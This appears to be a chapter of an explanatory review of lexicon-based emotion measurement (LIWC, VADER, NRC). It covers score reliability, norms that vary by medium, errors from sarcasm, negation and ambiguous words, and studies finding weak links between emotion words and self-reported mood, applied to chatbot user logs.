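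Neither alpha nor KR-20 shows whether two samples of a user's messages would get similar scores. Suppose users' true rates of negative emotion words average 0.49 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. If words were independent, the correlation between two samples would be about 0.14 with 200 words in each, 0.62 with 2,000 and 0.94 with 20,000. Clustering of emotion words would lower all three correlations. Low reliability also limits how well the scores can match what users report about their feelings.

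Free text is difficult for more sophisticated methods too. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) tested depression and worry scores based on numerical representations of meaning instead of word lists. When people responded by selecting words, the correlation between halves, adjusted for length, ranged from 0.79 to 0.89. It fell as low as 0.21 with free text, although other ways of scoring the same kind of text did considerably better.

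### No universal normal score

Even a precise score is hard to interpret without knowing what is normal for that kind of text. The averages below, in percent of all words, come from Pennebaker and colleagues' 2015 manual. The conversations include recordings of people going about their days, strangers in a waiting room and couples discussing their problems. For the essays, researchers asked people to write about deeply emotional topics.

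| Category | Tweets | Conversation | Blogs | *New York Times* | Emotional essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | 5.48 | 5.31 | 3.66 | 2.32 | 2.57 |
| Negative emotion | 2.14 | 1.19 | 2.06 | 1.45 | 2.12 |
| Sadness | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| *I*, *me*, *my* | 4.75 | 7.03 | 6.26 | 0.63 | 8.66 |
| Swear words | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

A user who scores 0.35 percent on sadness is well above average for conversation but below average for tweets and blogs. Tweets also contain as many negative emotion words as essays about deeply emotional topics. Swearing may explain part of this, because LIWC still counted swear words as negative emotion in 2015.

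The averages also describe each person's combined writing, not single messages. Pennebaker and colleagues merged each blogger's posts and each Twitter user's tweets before scoring them, and left out any text with fewer than 25 words.

LIWC-22 has narrower emotion lists than LIWC2015, so the 2015 averages can't be used as norms for LIWC-22 scores. Average sadness in conversation was 0.23 percent in LIWC2015 but is 0.06 percent in LIWC-22, and negative emotion fell from 1.19 to 0.49 percent, although the samples of conversation may differ too. Comparing chatbot users' LIWC-22 scores with the 2015 averages would make the users look unusually cheerful.

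Haber found large differences even between blogs and forums within the same company, where words such as *should* and *would* were nearly twice as common in the forums. Haber recommends rescaling scores to each medium's averages before comparing them. The study could not follow the same people across media, so some of the differences may come from different people using each medium.

The reference texts for LIWC-22 include no conversations with chatbots. Hunter and Grant raise a similar objection to studies of extremist forums, saying that these studies often apply LIWC to text very unlike its reference texts and barely discuss the problem. A request for help with a cover letter is unlike a tweet or a conversation with a friend, and chatbot users also paste in text that other people wrote. Researchers can compare a user with the average for other users of the same chatbot, calculated with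 the same version of LIWC. This would show whether the user's word use is unusual for that chatbot, but a lonely user will look normal if most of the chatbot's users are lonely.

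## Sarcasm, negation and other ways a count misreads a sentence

About three in ten of the emotion words that LIWC counts in Facebook posts do not express the emotion it counts them for. Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Right Words*, asked three judges to assess 1,000 status updates, each containing a word from LIWC's positive or negative emotion list, and decide whether the word contributed to that emotion in its sentence. A majority of judges said it did in 67.9 percent of the positive cases and 72.8 percent of the negative ones. The judges were lenient, accepting even the *happy* in "Happy New Year" as positive emotion. They also found the task hard, and all three agreed on only 74 percent of the words.

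An annotator then sorted 100 of the errors by cause. In 38 of them the word had a different sense from the one LIWC's makers intended, and in 15 it was a different part of speech, such as the *well* in "well, we cant afford to go to NYC". Negation caused 16 errors, wishes 6 and overly broad word stems 5. The other 24 were a mixture of memes, posts in other languages, clear sarcasm and anything else. (The published counts add up to 104, so a few errors may have had two causes.)

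These figures are for LIWC's 2007 dictionary, and the narrower emotion lists in LIWC-22 probably do better. Hunter and Grant checked LIWC-22 by hand on 2,771 words from eight users of a white nationalist forum and accepted 54 of its 55 emotion matches. But they rejected a match only if the word was used in a different sense from the category's, so a sarcastic *happy* might have passed. Accuracy also depends on the kind of text. Schwartz and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Bantum and Owen of a breast cancer support group, where only 31 percent of LIWC's matches conveyed the emotion. Those posts are probably closer to what people confide to a companion app than Facebook updates or extremist forum posts are.

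### Negation and wishes

A plain word list counts the *happy* in "I am not happy" as a positive word, according to *Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) and Other Lexicons*, part of the documentation for the text-analysis toolkit Conversational Featurizer. The sentence has four words, so it scores 25 percent on positive emotion, although the writer said the opposite.

LIWC-22 avoids some of these errors because its dictionary includes a number of negated phrases, such as *wasn't happy*. Hunter and Grant noticed that when LIWC-22 matches a phrase, it apparently stops counting the words inside it separately. In "I know what you mean", for example, it counts *you mean* as a thinking phrase and no longer counts *you* as a social word. This is a problem for the social category but helps with negation, because the *happy* in "I wasn't happy" should not raise the positive score. This only works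 for phrases in the dictionary, so "I haven't really been happy since March" would still score 14 percent on positive emotion unless the dictionary included that exact wording. Hunter and Grant give the example "I don't think I am upset", where the negation comes well before the word it reverses.

VADER's negation rule is more general but looks back only three words. Hutto and Gilbert illustrate it with the sentence "The food here isn't really all that great". But *isn't* is the fourth word before *great*, so NLTK's version of the program does not reverse the score for *great*. It also treats *really* as emphasis and raises the weight of *great* from 3.1 to 3.36, which makes the sentence's compound score 0.66. A user's message "my week wasn't really all that great" gets the same strongly positive score.

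When the rule does apply, it can overshoot. In "I'm not great today", it changes the score for *great* from 3.1 to −2.29, almost as negative as *horrible* at −2.5. Some people who say they are not great do feel that bad, but many are only a little tired.

Wishes are harder to catch because they name a feeling the writer lacks without using a negation. LIWC scores "I wish I was happy" at 20 percent positive emotion, and VADER has no rule for wishes.

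### One word, several meanings

*People who use more happy words are not necessarily happier* (Warren, 2019) describes a version of LIWC that counts *pretty* as a positive word. If a user says of her birthday, "it was pretty terrible," one of the four words counts as positive, so the message scores 25 percent for positive emotion. But *pretty* only indicates how terrible the birthday was. If *terrible* is on the negative list, the two words cancel out, and an unhappy message looks like one with mixed feelings.

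Messages that people send a chatbot for work cause many errors of this kind. *Miss* was among the most frequent negative emotion words in the Facebook posts, with 158,274 matches in 12.7 million updates. "Did I miss a comma?" would score 20 percent on negative emotion, close to the 25 percent for "I already miss him." The 2007 dictionary also contained the stem "numb*", which was meant to detect people who feel numb but also matched *number*, so a user who asked for help with phone numbers in a spreadsheet would have looked distressed.

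Schwartz and colleagues tried to reduce these errors by removing ambiguous words from the lists. They scored each word by multiplying the share of its uses in its most common part of speech by the share of those uses with the most frequent meaning, then squaring the result. Removing words that scored 0.5 or less raised the share of correct matches from 70.4 to 77.3 percent, but it also discarded 529 of the 1,000 matches. A stricter cutoff of 0.9 discarded 763 matches and left a slightly lower share correct, 75.5 percent. Losing half the matches may be acceptable with millions of posts, but it would leave too little data on a single chatbot user, who may type one sadness word in a fortnight.

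Exaggeration is a special case of the same problem. "I'm dying, that joke killed me" scores 17 percent for negative emotion because *killed*, one of its six words, matches the stem "kill*" on the 2007 list, even though the writer is laughing. A man who has just told the chatbot about his scan results may also write "I'm dying" and mean it literally, and the two words alone can't distinguish the cases. A chatbot company that looks for suicide risk with a list of words such as *die* and *kill* therefore also has to sort through messages from people who say they are dying of boredom.

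A lexicon will score some sentences wrongly whether or not it counts swear words as negative emotion. In "damn, that octopus is good, lol", one of the Facebook posts, the 2007 dictionary counted *damn* as negative emotion, although the writer was enjoying a meal. LIWC-22 avoids this error by counting swear words separately, but it gives "damn this whole damn day" a negative emotion score of zero. The 2007 dictionary correctly counted that sentence as negative, with a score of 40 percent.

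Slang and emoji change faster than lexicons do. The *bad* in "I got pranked sooooo bad" raised the negative score of another Facebook post, although it means something like "thoroughly". Current versions of VADER replace each emoji with a short description before scoring, so the loudly crying face adds the word *crying*, even though many younger users type it when they are laughing. *Lol* can make a message score too positive. VADER gives "haven't left the house since tuesday lol" a compound score of 0.42, entirely because of the last word, but a friend would probably read that *lol* as a way to make an uncomfortable admission easier to send.

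### Distress without emotion words

"I gave my dog away today" scores zero on both LIWC's emotion categories and VADER. Most readers would expect the writer to be sad, and a clinician might be alarmed, because people who are planning suicide sometimes give away what they care about. Or the user may just have moved to a flat that doesn't allow pets. Either way, someone should ask why, but nobody who sees only a score of zero would have a reason to.

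Mohammad's (2020) survey *Sentiment Analysis* gives a milder example: "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off." It conveys frustration without any openly negative word. The survey also describes the reverse case, in which a sentence reports a terrible event but leaves the speaker's feelings unclear. Someone who says that the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis may be grieving or may just be reporting the news. Chatbot users who ask for help with a history essay will write many such sentences.

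Researchers have tested VADER on stories written to avoid emotion words. The stories come from *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a set of 480 short texts for studying how language models represent emotion, which also includes neutral counterparts. VADER's scores for the most intense stories differed from its scores for neutral texts, but the words responsible were plot details, such as *died* in stories about medical failures and *withdrawal* in stories about financial betrayal. VADER was in effect measuring subject matter. None of the 441 strongly weighted words it recognised was the name of an emotion. Scores for moderately emotional stories did not differ from neutral scores to a statistically significant degree, but scores for neutral texts with a vivid technical vocabulary did, because of words such as *error* and *block*. In comparisons between individual emotions, the scores tended to run in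 the wrong direction.

Lexicons miss a good deal even when people state their feelings openly. Hunter and Grant looked for words that belonged in a LIWC-22 category but weren't on its list, and estimated that the program found only 59 percent of the emotion words and 42 percent of the anger words. LIWC's affect list contains *regret* and *guilt* but not *sorry*. Hunter and Grant left out implied feelings, which no word list could be expected to find, so LIWC must catch an even smaller share of all expressed emotion. The samples were small (24 anger words in total), and other researchers might have identified different missing words.

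### Sarcasm

If a user typed "Great, another weekend with nobody to talk to," nearly every reader would call the message lonely. LIWC's 2007 positive emotion list includes *great*, so the message scores 12.5 percent for positive emotion and zero for negative. VADER also rates it positive, with a compound score of 0.62.

Sarcasm causes a worse error than most of those above because it reverses the score. When LIWC counts the *miss* in "Did I miss a comma?", it adds a negative word to a neutral message. Counting the *great* in "Great, another weekend with nobody to talk to" adds a positive word to a negative message, so the score ends up twice as far from the truth. The sarcasm depends on that positive word. If the user had typed "Terrible" instead, the complaint would have been literal and LIWC would have counted it as negative.

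*Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context* (2018) notes that sarcastic remarks often express a positive sentiment about a negative situation, and that superlatives such as *greatest*, *best* and *nicest* are common in them. VADER scores these remarks as even more positive because it gives strong words more weight. Emphasis also raises its scores. "What a great day" scores 0.62 and "What a GREAT day!!!" scores 0.77, although a reader may recognize the sarcasm by the capitals and exclamation marks.

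Some sarcastic sentences contain a clue that a lexicon could find. In "I love being ignored", a positive word clashes with a negative one, which *A Survey on Automated Sarcasm Detection on Twitter* (2022) calls explicit incongruity. A count that subtracts one from the other scores the message as neutral, which is wrong but closer than positive. The 2018 study made better use of the clash by giving its sarcasm classifiers a signal for whether a remark contained both kinds of word. But in the message about the weekend, the negative part is a situation, so the reader has to know that people generally don't want to be alone for two days.

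Even that isn't always true, because a nurse who has just worked twelve shifts in a row might type the same sentence about the weekend and mean it. Her friends would know that she meant it because they know about her week, and a chatbot might interpret it correctly if she had complained about her patients an hour earlier. A researcher with a file of separate messages can't tell. People also need to see the surrounding thread to judge the tone of Reddit comments, so the problem isn't limited to software.

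### How often sarcasm causes errors

Fewer papers measure how lexicons perform on sarcastic text than warn about it. The Facebook study gives a rough upper limit: if all 24 errors in its "other" group had been sarcastic, sarcasm would account for about 7 percent of LIWC's matches, far less than words with several senses. The true figure must be lower, since the group also included memes and foreign languages. The share could be higher among people who use a companion app to complain about their day.

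The kind of error a tool makes matters as well as the number. *Context is Important in Depressive Language* (2024) compared VADER with RoBERTa, a neural network that takes surrounding words into account and had been trained on tweets. A researcher labelled 200 Reddit posts as positive, neutral or negative. VADER matched 69 percent of the labels and RoBERTa 66 percent, a difference that means little because the labels came from one person. RoBERTa's mistakes were mostly emotional posts that it called neutral, while VADER more often confused positive posts with negative ones. The researchers chose RoBERTa because they considered a reversed score the more serious mistake, which seems right for anyone looking for distress.

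Programs that detect sarcasm could in principle correct a lexicon's scores. Many of them were trained on tweets that the writers had marked with a hashtag such as #sarcasm. One data set in the Twitter survey had 9,767 sarcastic tweets and an equal number of others. Hashtags make labelling easy, but people probably add them when they think readers might miss the sarcasm, and they don't add them to messages to a chatbot.

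Detectors trained on one collection of sarcasm also do poorly on others, according to *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024). Training a model on all the collections together didn't help. The researchers compared the collections on 17 LIWC categories to find out why, and concluded that sarcasm comes in different forms, some meant to hurt strangers and some meant to amuse friends. A chatbot user's sarcasm about their own empty weekend is arguably different from both, so a detector's published accuracy may be a poor predictor of its accuracy on chatbot logs.

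Large language models detect sarcasm better than earlier detectors. *Leveraging ChatGPT As Text Annotation Tool For Sentiment Analysis* (2023) compared ChatGPT with lexicon programs on a set of tweets and a set of Amazon reviews, and concluded that ChatGPT could handle sarcasm, irony and emoji. It illustrates the point about sarcasm with an example tweet, which can show that ChatGPT is able to recognize sarcasm but not how often it fails. *RAM-SD* (2026) describes language models as the state of the art in sarcasm detection, but reports that their answers still depend on how researchers word the instructions and that they have trouble with cultural nuance. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, likewise concludes that larger models do not necessarily understand sarcasm that depends on culture or context. It cites a benchmark in which models did worse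 on varieties such as Indian English than on varieties such as British English, especially for sarcasm.

Sarcasm is hard to detect in writing partly because there is no tone of voice. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025) tested combinations of text, sound and video on a Chinese and an English data set. The table gives the F1 scores, where 100 is perfect.

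| What the system received | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Text and video | 67.4 | 64.6 |
| Text and sound | 73.5 | 70.3 |
| Sound and video | 71.5 | 71.2 |
| All three | 74.7 | 73.3 |

Adding sound to text and video raised the score by 7 to 9 points, while adding text to sound and video raised it by only 2 or 3. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of tone, because a recording also contains the words. The systems used open models from 2024 and 2025, and the best current models would probably score higher, but a typed message has no tone of voice for any model to analyze.

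### Do the errors average out?

LIWC's makers reply that such errors seldom matter, because a writer's other words will outweigh a misread *mad*. The argument holds for random errors. If a random 5 percent of every user's matches are wrong, regardless of mood, all scores shift by a similar amount and the ranking of users stays almost unchanged once there is enough text.

Random errors weaken correlations until there is enough text for them to average out. Suppose that half of the variation in users' positive emotion scores comes from misread words and is unrelated to their mood. A correlation of 0.40 between mood and correctly counted words would then shrink to 0.40 × √0.5, or 0.28. A researcher would underestimate the correlation but still get its direction right, and could bring it closer to 0.40 by collecting more messages.

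Errors that depend on the person don't disappear in this way. If a user often says "mad happy", for example, the habit raises her anger score in good months and bad, so researchers can partly avoid the error by comparing her only with herself.

That solution fails if the errors depend on a user's mood. A user might type 10,000 words to a companion app in a good month and 10,000 in a bad one. She might use 200 positive words sincerely and 10 sarcastically in the good month, but only 150 sincerely in the bad month.

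| | Good month | Bad month, same amount of sarcasm | Bad month, more sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere positive words | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Sarcastic positive words | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Positive score | 2.1% | 1.6% | 2.2% |

If she is equally sarcastic in both months, the score falls by half a percentage point, the same as the fall in sincere words, and LIWC's defenders would be right about her. But if she jokes more when she is low and uses 70 positive words sarcastically that month, her score rises slightly even though she feels worse.

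More text makes this problem worse. If words occur independently, the standard error of the difference between 2.1 and 2.2 percent is about 0.2 points with 10,000 words a month, so a careful researcher would report no change. With a million words in each condition, from many users like her, the standard error falls to 0.02 points, a fifth of the difference, and the researcher would confidently conclude that these users are more cheerful in their bad months. The same error can occur when researchers average the posts of a whole region.

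The 70 sarcastic words are an assumption, and people may not joke more when they are low. But other errors could also vary with mood. Someone who is depressed has more reason to type "I can't enjoy anything" or "I wish I was happy", and each of these can add a positive word to the count. The LIWC argument about *mad* doesn't help, because it relies on the other words in the text pointing the right way, and a person who is being sarcastic may keep it up for a whole conversation. Researchers could have people read a sample of matched words from good days and bad days, then compare the share of errors in the two. An overall accuracy figure, such as the 70.4 percent for Facebook, can't show whether the error rate changes with mood.

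### Mohammad's advice on using lexicons

Saif Mohammad, who created several of the NRC lexicons, wrote a short guide to using them, *Practical and Ethical Considerations* (2020). He advises researchers to make claims about words rather than feelings, for example that the use of anger words grew by 20 percent, not that anger did. He also recommends comparing one set of texts with another, such as this year's messages with last year's, because a figure like five anger words per hundred means little by itself. He says researchers should use hundreds or thousands of instances and never judge a single sentence by the emotional associations of its words.

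A company that scans each message with a word list to decide whether to show a crisis line is going against the last piece of advice. A false alarm probably does little harm, since the user only sees a phone number, but when the list misses a message, such as the one about the dog, a user who may need that number doesn't see it.

Mohammad suggests looking up the most frequent matches in the data and removing words that don't fit. This takes an afternoon and can catch large errors. In the Facebook posts, *like* was the second most frequent word on the positive list, with 774,663 matches, and people often use it without any feeling, as in "it looks like rain". For a chatbot that helps with code, *error* and *kill* (a command that stops a program) would be obvious words to remove.

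He also warns that lexicons contain the prejudices of the people who labelled the words. Some entries give low valence to the names of demographic groups. A user who belongs to such a group and often mentions it would seem unhappier than someone who wrote the same messages about another group, and more text would not correct the difference. Automatic translations, which exist for the NRC Emotion Lexicon in over 100 languages, add more mistakes.

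Even the direction of a change in positive words needs checking against other evidence, since the user who was more sarcastic in her bad month used more positive words while feeling worse. Mohammad's guide may therefore be too generous when it says that a marked increase in anger words probably indicates that anger increased, even if nobody can say by how much. That may usually be right for anger words, but it doesn't carry over to positive words.

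## Do emotion words track what a person feels?

LIWC's makers report that correlations between word categories and people's questionnaire answers usually fall between 0.05 and 0.40 and average about 0.15 to 0.20. People who use more emotion words therefore tend to report more emotion, but the relationship is weak. Several independent tests have found correlations near the bottom of this range, or none. The higher correlations come mostly from studies in which researchers asked people to describe their feelings or the events of their day.

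### What a correlation of 0.2 is worth

Suppose users of a companion app rate their mood from 0 to 100, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. A researcher who guesses 60 for everyone, without reading their messages, will be within 39 points of the actual rating for 95 percent of users. If negative emotion words correlate with mood at −0.2, and one user's score for those words is a standard deviation above average, the best guess for that user drops to 56 and the margin of error shrinks from 39 points to 38.

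Sorting people works little better. A user in the half with more negative words has a 56 percent chance of also being in the unhappier half, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Even a correlation of 0.4, the top of the range, raises this only to 63 percent. If the company flags the tenth of users with the most negative words, about 17 percent of them will belong to the most distressed tenth. Picking users at random would get 10 percent, and either way the company would miss most of the people it was looking for. (These figures assume that both scores follow a bell curve, which is generous to the word count, since many users have no matches at all.)

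A larger study makes a weak correlation easier to detect, but guesses about how any one user feels remain just as poor. With about 194 people, a researcher has an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, and with 10,000 people detection is practically certain.

More text per user would strengthen the correlation with mood somewhat, because it is weak partly due to unreliable scores. Under the assumptions used earlier, scores from two 2,000-word samples of a user's writing would correlate at 0.62. If a score with that reliability correlated with mood at 0.20, the correlation would rise to about 0.25 with unlimited text.

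### Posts on Facebook and Twitter

Among 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users, scores on the PANAS, a standard questionnaire on positive and negative emotion, had correlations of between 0.1 and 0.2 with how often their posts used LIWC's emotion words. With rare exceptions, the correlations stayed that low whichever period around the survey the posts came from. They were also low for people who said they often express their emotions on social media, for whom stronger correlations would be expected.

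The PANAS in this comparison measured how people usually feel. A generally cheerful person may have posted during a bad week, so their words could have accurately reflected that week without matching their questionnaire score. In a fairer test, researchers repeatedly ask people how they feel around the time they post. They can then compare the same person at different moments (a within-person comparison) as well as different people with each other (a between-person comparison).

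Negative words and unhappiness can be correlated differently across people than within one person over time. A man who habitually swears and complains may use more negative words than his neighbor and also be unhappier than she is, which produces a positive correlation between people. But on his worst days he might write less and complain less, so the correlation within his own messages would be negative. A company that wants to notice when a user is getting worse needs the within-person correlation, but most of the older evidence is about differences between people.

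Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) used four studies in which young adults reported their feelings throughout the day (*Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into...*). These reports and the emotion words in the participants' Facebook posts did not predict each other.

Facebook posts contain information about their writers' feelings that the word count missed, even if people post what makes them look good. Kross and colleagues had judges rate how emotional the same posts were, and these ratings predicted how the writers felt in every analysis.

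The researchers also ran simulations with more data. As the number of observations grew, the relation between emotion words and feelings became statistically significant, but in three of the six models it had the wrong sign. Chatbot companies have far more text than any psychologist, so a company could find a highly significant relation between positive words and mood in its logs and not be able to tell that it was backwards without questionnaire answers to check it against.

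### Speech and typing in daily life

In *The Language of Well-Being*, Sun, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) looked for the same relation in speech. Students at an American university wore a small device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes. Four times a day they also rated how happy they had been in the past hour and how much positive and negative emotion they had felt. The researchers matched each report with the student's speech from the surrounding three hours, which gave them 1,579 observations, averaging 177 words each, from 185 people.

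LIWC's emotion categories were unrelated to the students' reports. The standardized regression coefficient, which can be read much like a correlation, was 0.00 between positive emotion words and positive emotion, and 0.01 between negative emotion words and negative emotion. The researchers repeated the analysis with different rules for how much speech to require and how to match it with the reports, and again found no relationship.

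The samples were short, which partly explains these results. At the average rates for conversation in LIWC's 2015 manual, a 177-word sample would contain about nine positive emotion words and two negative ones, and two-thirds of such samples would contain no sadness words. The missing correlation for sadness is therefore weak evidence against the sadness list. Sample length is a less convincing explanation for the broader categories. The 95 percent confidence interval for the negative emotion correlation runs from −0.05 to 0.07. Even if only a quarter of the variation in those scores reflected real changes in word use and the rest was sampling error, the upper limit would correspond to a true correlation of only 0.14.

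Listeners did better here too. Research assistants who heard the recordings, without knowing the students' own ratings, agreed with them at 0.37 on changes in positive emotion and 0.16 on changes in negative emotion. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with Facebook posts, because the assistants also heard tone of voice. But the agreement shows that the students' ratings were not just noise.

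The number of words a student spoke tracked positive emotion better (0.20) than any emotion category did. Students who were talking more reported feeling happier, though either could have led to the other. They also reported less positive emotion when they talked about mathematics. Their speech therefore gave some indication of mood, but more through what they were doing than through the emotion words they used.

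Sun and colleagues also found no significant correlations when they compared students with one another, using about 2,500 words from each of 248 students. With so few people, the study could reliably detect only correlations above 0.18 for positive emotion and 0.20 for negative emotion, so it can't rule out the average that LIWC's makers report. The null result within persons is stronger evidence, because that analysis could detect effects of 0.11 or 0.12.

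*In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* (Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues, 2022) compared speech with typing in a Belgian field study. Sixty young Dutch speakers received ten short surveys a day for two weeks. After each survey, an app asked them to record about a minute of speech on what they had done and how it had made them feel. They also installed a keyboard that logged what they typed on their phones, whatever the purpose. The researchers ended up with 1,015 recordings and 3,929 hour-long stretches of typing, each matched with a survey.

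In the recordings, happier moments came with more positive emotion words and fewer negative ones. The significant correlations between spoken words and momentary emotions ranged from 0.11 to 0.25 in size, and a model based on spoken words predicted about 10 percent of the variation in happiness in data it was not trained on. In the typing, no category of emotion words correlated significantly with any emotion after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The typed words predicted at most 1 percent of the variation.

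An average stretch of typing had about 82 words, and an average recording had about 61. But the Dutch version of LIWC recognized only 54 percent of the typed words, because of typos and abbreviations, compared with 87 percent of the spoken words, which came from transcripts that the researchers had corrected by hand. That leaves about 45 recognized words in a stretch of typing and 53 in a recording, too small a gap to explain why the correlation disappeared. The instruction to talk about feelings is a more likely reason, although the spelling may have contributed.

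The recordings may also make LIWC look slightly more accurate than it is. Participants made a recording after only 19 percent of the surveys they completed, and they may have skipped it when they had little to say or didn't want to talk about how they felt.

### Diaries and induced moods

*Detecting Well-Being via Computerized Content Analysis of Brief Diary Entries* (Tov, Ng and colleagues, 2013) reports two diary studies that are among the more favorable evidence for LIWC. In the first, 206 students in Singapore rated their emotions that day and described one positive and one negative event every night for three weeks. The descriptions averaged only nine words, so each student wrote about 345 words. The researchers combined each student's entries into a single text and compared its LIWC scores with the student's average ratings. In the second study, 139 students did much the same twice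 a week for eight weeks, but rated their emotions over the past week. They wrote about 266 words each.

| LIWC category and self-reported emotion | Daily diary | Twice-weekly diary |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion words and positive emotion | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Negative emotion words and sadness | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Negative emotion words and anger | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Negative emotion words and stress | 0.09 | 0.22 |
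| Anger words and anger | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Sadness words and sadness | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Negative words tracked feelings fairly well in both studies, given how little the students wrote, but positive words did so only in the first. Tov and colleagues think the second diary recorded too few events, 0.57 a day instead of two, so that events the students left out affected their ratings.

The sadness category did not track sadness in either study, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it on chatbot logs. The average student used only about two sadness words in the whole diary, which may be one reason, but anger words were rarer still and tracked anger in both studies. Tov and colleagues suggest that anger and fear are more arousing than sadness, so people remember the details better and describe them more distinctively, but they did not test this explanation.

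LIWC's emotion scores also did not correlate significantly with life satisfaction in either study, with all four correlations between −0.11 and 0.06. Even these diaries therefore support LIWC only as a measure of unpleasant emotion, not of wellbeing as a whole.

The researchers had more success when they combined emotion words with topic words. For example, they counted an event as a positive family event if the description included a family word and a positive emotion word but no negative words. On days when a student reported such an event, satisfaction with family was 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale. The effects were smaller in the second study. Because LIWC counted *friend* as a positive emotion word, the method also could not code "quarreled with a friend" as a negative event.

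The highest correlation comes from Kleinberg's experiment in *Manipulating emotions for ground truth emotion analysis* (2020). He randomly assigned 517 people to watch one of three two-minute videos. The happy group saw the song "Hakuna Matata" from *The Lion King*, the sad group saw the death of Simba's father, and the neutral group saw a documentary about magnets. Everyone then rated their current emotions and wrote at least 500 characters expressing them.

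LIWC's Tone score averaged 51.8 out of 100 in the happy group, 40.2 in the neutral group and 18.6 in the sad group. The happy and sad groups differed by 0.99 standard deviations, which psychologists call a large effect. A random text from the happy group would score higher than a random text from the sad group about 74 percent of the time. Because people were assigned to groups at random, the videos must have caused the difference, which no study of existing posts can establish.

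Tone also accounted for 31 percent of the variation in self-reported happiness, equivalent to a correlation of 0.55. The 1999 essay test is a reason to doubt this figure, because correlations tend to be too high when researchers have deliberately made the groups different. The inflation seems modest here. If the 31 percent covers all three groups together, the published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of about 0.46 within the groups, which is still more than twice the usual correlation, from texts of only 122 words.

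The design of Kleinberg's study favored LIWC. Participants first rated eight emotions, so the names of feelings were fresh in their minds, and were then asked to put their own feelings into words. People often don't do that when they write to a friend, tell a joke or ask for help with a spreadsheet. Even so, LIWC explained less than a third of the variation in happiness. Other lexicons did worse, and the NRC lexicon explained only 16 percent.

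### Counting different words instead of all words

A user who types *sad* ten times gets the same LIWC score as one who types ten different words for sadness. In *Natural Emotion Vocabularies as Windows on Distress and Well-being*, Vine, Boyd and Pennebaker asked whether the variety of a person's emotion words is more informative than their frequency. They calculated the number of different emotion words in a text as a percentage of its total words, using a list of 92 negative and 53 positive words that mainly name feelings.

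They applied this measure to essays by 1,567 students, who spent 20 minutes writing down their thoughts, perceptions and feelings as they occurred. Students who used a wider variety of negative words reported worse moods before writing (a correlation of 0.19) and after it (0.21). Those who used a wider variety of positive words reported more positive moods before (0.19) and after (0.22). These correlations are close to the average that LIWC's makers report for ordinary word counts, so counting the words differently does not seem to solve the problem.

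The link with depression was weaker. Variety of negative words correlated with depressive symptoms at 0.11, and this fell to −0.01 when Vine and colleagues controlled for general vocabulary and the overall share of positive and negative words. The students answered the depression questionnaire late in the semester, more than two months after writing the essay, which may have lowered the correlation. But a gap of that length should matter little if variety measures a lasting tendency, and the variety scores were not very stable. Variety of negative words in September correlated with the same measure in December at only 0.18.

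The students with larger vocabularies for negative emotions were doing worse, which contradicts the common self-help advice to learn more words for emotions. Vine and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the words did any harm. Unhappy people have more occasion to name unhappy feelings, and naming them might even help.

The same researchers also analyzed 35,385 blogs, but this second study reveals little about feelings because the bloggers never reported theirs. Its measures of wellbeing were other LIWC categories, such as words about illness and leisure, so the researchers were comparing one word count with another. Dividing by the number of words also fails to make blogs of different lengths comparable. The longest blog had 481,983 words, and with only 92 negative words on the list, its score could not exceed 0.02, however unhappy its writer was, while the average score was 0.29.

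Measuring the variety of emotion words also doesn't solve the older problem of identifying whose emotion a word describes. Vine and colleagues illustrate their formula with a sentence that begins "he was so angry at me". The formula counts *angry* toward the writer's emotional vocabulary, although the angry person is someone else.

### Why some studies find a correlation and others don't

The studies differ in several ways at once. The table gives the correlation between emotion words and the matching self-reported emotion, and leaves out variety scores.

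| Study | What people were saying or writing | Words per score | Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Everyday talk with other people | 177 | Within persons | About 0 |
| Sun and colleagues | Everyday talk with other people | About 2,500 | Between persons | None significant |
| Carlier and colleagues | Ordinary typing on a phone | 82 | Within persons | None significant |
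| Carlier and colleagues | Recordings about their day and feelings | 61 | Within persons | Up to 0.25 |
| Tov and colleagues | Good and bad events, daily | About 345 | Between persons | 0.19 positive, up to 0.32 negative |
| Tov and colleagues | Good and bad events, twice a week | About 266 | Between persons | 0.05 positive, up to 0.30 negative |
| Kleinberg | Their feelings at that moment | 122 | Between persons | 0.55 |

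The amount of text doesn't explain the pattern. The American students spoke 2,500 words, while the people who wrote after a video produced only 122, yet only the short texts showed a clear correlation. A precise score still requires a lot of text, for the reasons given earlier, but even a precise score may not correlate with what a person feels.

Whether a study compared different people or the same person at different times doesn't explain the mixed results either. Within-person correlations appeared in the Belgian recordings but not in the Belgian typing, and between-person correlations appeared in the Singapore diaries but not in the American speech.

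The results differ according to whether researchers asked people to describe their feelings or experiences. When they did, emotion words correlated somewhat with what people felt, most strongly when the request was for their feelings at that moment. Otherwise, the correlation was close to zero or too small to detect. The Belgian study is the best single piece of evidence because the same people produced both kinds of text in the same two weeks.

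This is to be expected, because a word count ignores why a word was used. People describing a feeling will probably choose emotion words that fit it, but they also use *great* and *sorry* for other reasons, such as when arranging to meet a friend. Sun and colleagues point out that their recordings captured a lot of mundane talk, such as ordering food, in which emotion words may have little to do with emotion.

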